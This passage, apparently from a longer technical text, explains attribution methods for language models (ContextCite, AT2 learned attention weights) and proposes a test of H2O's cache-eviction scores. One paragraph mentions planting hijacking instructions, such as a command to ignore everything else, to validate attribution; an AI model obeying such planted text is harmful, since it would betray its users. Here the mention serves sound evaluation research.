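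Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with several scores that take less compute, including attention. For the attention score, they averaged each token's weight over all heads and layers, then summed the averages within each sentence. They tested Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that combine facts from several documents, and summaries of news articles.

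They measured success in two ways. The first is how far the log-probability of the statement falls when they delete the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. A fall of 1 makes the statement 2.7 times less likely. The second is the rank correlation, across random deletions, between the total score of the remaining sentences and the actual probability of the statement. The first measure depends only on the top of the ranking, while the second also tests the scores of the other sentences.

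ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat every other score on both measures. Simply averaging the attention weights came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that attention isn't consistently reliable for identifying which sentences caused a statement.

Ablation scores need a separate check, because both measures of their success are also based on deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues provided one by planting instructions that hijacked the model's answer, such as a command to ignore everything else. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

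### Learning which heads to trust

The failure on Phi-3-mini could mean that its attention weights contain little information about influence, or that averaging loses the information. To find out, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced the average with a weighted sum. Their method, AT2, gives each source (a token or a sentence) the score

score = Σₕ *θ*ₕ · *A*ₕ,

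where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. *A*ₕ is the attention that head *h* gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and *θ*ₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. If all the coefficients are equal, this is averaged attention.

AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. The researchers ran 32 ablations for each of 2,000 training examples. In each ablation, they blocked attention to a random half of the context's tokens in all layers and heads, then recorded the probability of the original answer. They started with equal coefficients and adjusted them until the scores predicted these probabilities as well as possible.

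Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but the developer has to do it only once per model. ContextCite needs at least 32 new passes for every statement it analyses, so it reaches the same total within about 2,000 statements. Once trained, AT2 scores a context in less than half the time of one pass, even when it has to recompute attention weights that the kernel discarded.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. They used the same two measures as before, but deleted the top five sources. AT2 beat averaged attention on both models, for both single tokens and sentences. It did about as well as a ContextCite-style model fitted separately to each example with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly.

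The Phi model's attention weights thus contain much of the information needed to predict the effect of removing a token, but averaging the weights loses it. This also answers part of the 2019 dispute, because low agreement between averaged attention and influence in a language model may result from the averaging, and so doesn't show that attention is uninformative.

AT2 performed about as well when it learned its coefficients from a general collection of instructions as when it learned them from the dataset under test. Which of a model's heads are reliable therefore seems fairly stable across datasets, at least for tasks that involve answering from a given text.

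### Why averaging works for one model and fails for another

Attention heads in the same model can attend to very different tokens. Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25" in the report, while two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, attended mostly to words with no obvious connection to the statement. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 gave higher scores to tokens related to the field goals, as did a linear model fitted to 256 ablations.

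Averaging attention weights across heads can rank an irrelevant token above the right one, even if some heads identify the right one almost perfectly. Suppose a model has 100 heads, and the useful ones give the token "21" a weight of 0.30 while the others give it 0.001. If every head gives a comma 0.02, the comma has the higher average whenever six or fewer heads are useful.

| Useful heads | Average weight of "21" | Average weight of the comma |
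|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 20 of 100 | 0.061 | 0.02 |

The comma ranks above "21" with five useful heads but below it with twenty. A weighted sum that counts only the useful heads ranks "21" first in both cases.

The learned coefficients fit this explanation. The large ones are concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. If fewer of Phi's heads carry useful information, an average over all of them is more likely to hide it. But two models are too few to establish this, and other differences between them, such as the strength of their attention sinks, could also contribute.

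This is a problem for SpAtten, which pools attention over all heads, but not for H2O, which ranks tokens separately in each head. H2O does give every head the same number of cache slots, though a head with a coefficient near zero may need far fewer than one that finds the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 for shortening the context. They used 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires two passages that are mixed in with several irrelevant ones. The model first answered each question with all the passages, then answered again with only the highest-scoring ones. Selecting passages by AT2 improved the answers more than using averaged attention or 32 ablations per question. As with the drafts in LORE-KV, the attention comes from an answer the model has already written.

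### Attention to steps of reasoning

A reasoning model's answer depends on its own intermediate steps as well as on the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore blocked attention to parts of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B and measured how this changed the probability of its final answer. They used a dataset of questions that require reasoning about a paragraph and another of survey questions about world affairs. AT2 again predicted the effects better than averaged attention and about as well as many separate ablations.

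In one example, the model considered how often television news favours the governing party. Averaged attention gave about 25 sentences of the reasoning at least a fifth of the top sentence's score, compared with 13 for AT2 and 9 for the 256 ablations. Averaged attention therefore made the influence on this answer look much more widely spread than the ablations indicated. This is a single example, and the two better methods, AT2 and ablation, also disagreed about several sentences.

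Blocking a step after the model has written its reasoning measures how much the answer still depends on that step, but not everything the step caused. If the model makes a plan in its second sentence and carries it out over the next thirty, those thirty sentences remain in the context when the plan is blocked. To measure the plan's full effect, researchers would have to replace it and have the model rewrite the reasoning that follows.

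### What learned attention still misses

AT2 adds up the effects of separate sources, so it can't represent cases where two tokens matter only together, or where either one is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limit, which is that attention helps produce the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model picks. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to words relevant to both, even when it writes "cat".

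Attention from the answer also shows only what the model reads directly at that stage. AT2 still predicts the effects of blocking, which also cuts off indirect paths. This probably works for sentences because much of the information moves only a short distance. If a full stop has stored a summary of its sentence, the answer may attend to the full stop instead of the words, but the attention still counts towards the right sentence. If tokens were scored individually, the full stop would get some of the credit that belongs to the words.

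### How to test H2O's own score

None of these experiments tests the accumulated attention score. The attention scores in ContextCite and AT2 use only queries from the answer. At the end of prefill, H2O's score uses only queries from the prompt, favours early tokens and differs from head to head. Good results for AT2 are therefore not evidence that heavy hitters influence the output.

A direct test would compare the accumulated score of each token with the effect of removing that token:

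1. Run the model on a prompt of, say, 1,000 tokens that contains a document but no question yet. Record every token's accumulated score in each head.
2. Add a question, let the model answer with the full cache, and save its probabilities for each token of the answer.
3. Evict one document token from all heads, leave the rest of the cache and all positions unchanged, and have the model process the same question and answer again. Measure how far the probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Restore the token and repeat for the next one.
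4. Do the same while blocking attention to the token from the start, so that no later token can pick up its information.
5. Compare both sets of effects with the accumulated scores, and check how many of the 200 most influential tokens H2O would keep at a 20% budget.

Testing several questions about the same document would show whether a token's score predicts its influence in general or only for some questions. The fifth step should both count shared tokens and calculate a rank correlation, because a ranking can identify the correct 20% of tokens and still have a τ of only about 0.3.

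The test would also need to compare the accumulated score with simple rankings, such as token position. If position predicts a token's influence equally well, the score adds nothing beyond its bias toward early text. Replacing each heavy hitter with a neutral token, such as a line break, would separate sinks from tokens whose content matters. Since H2O removes hundreds of tokens at once, the researchers should also evict random groups of tokens and fit a linear model to the results, as ContextCite does with sentences.

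Comparing eviction with blocking would be the most informative part. If accumulated scores predicted the effects of eviction but not of blocking, heavy hitters would be the tokens that must stay in the cache after prefill, but not necessarily the ones that shaped the answer. If the scores predicted neither, H2O's good results would have to come from something else, such as its recent window, the sinks it keeps or the redundancy of the text.
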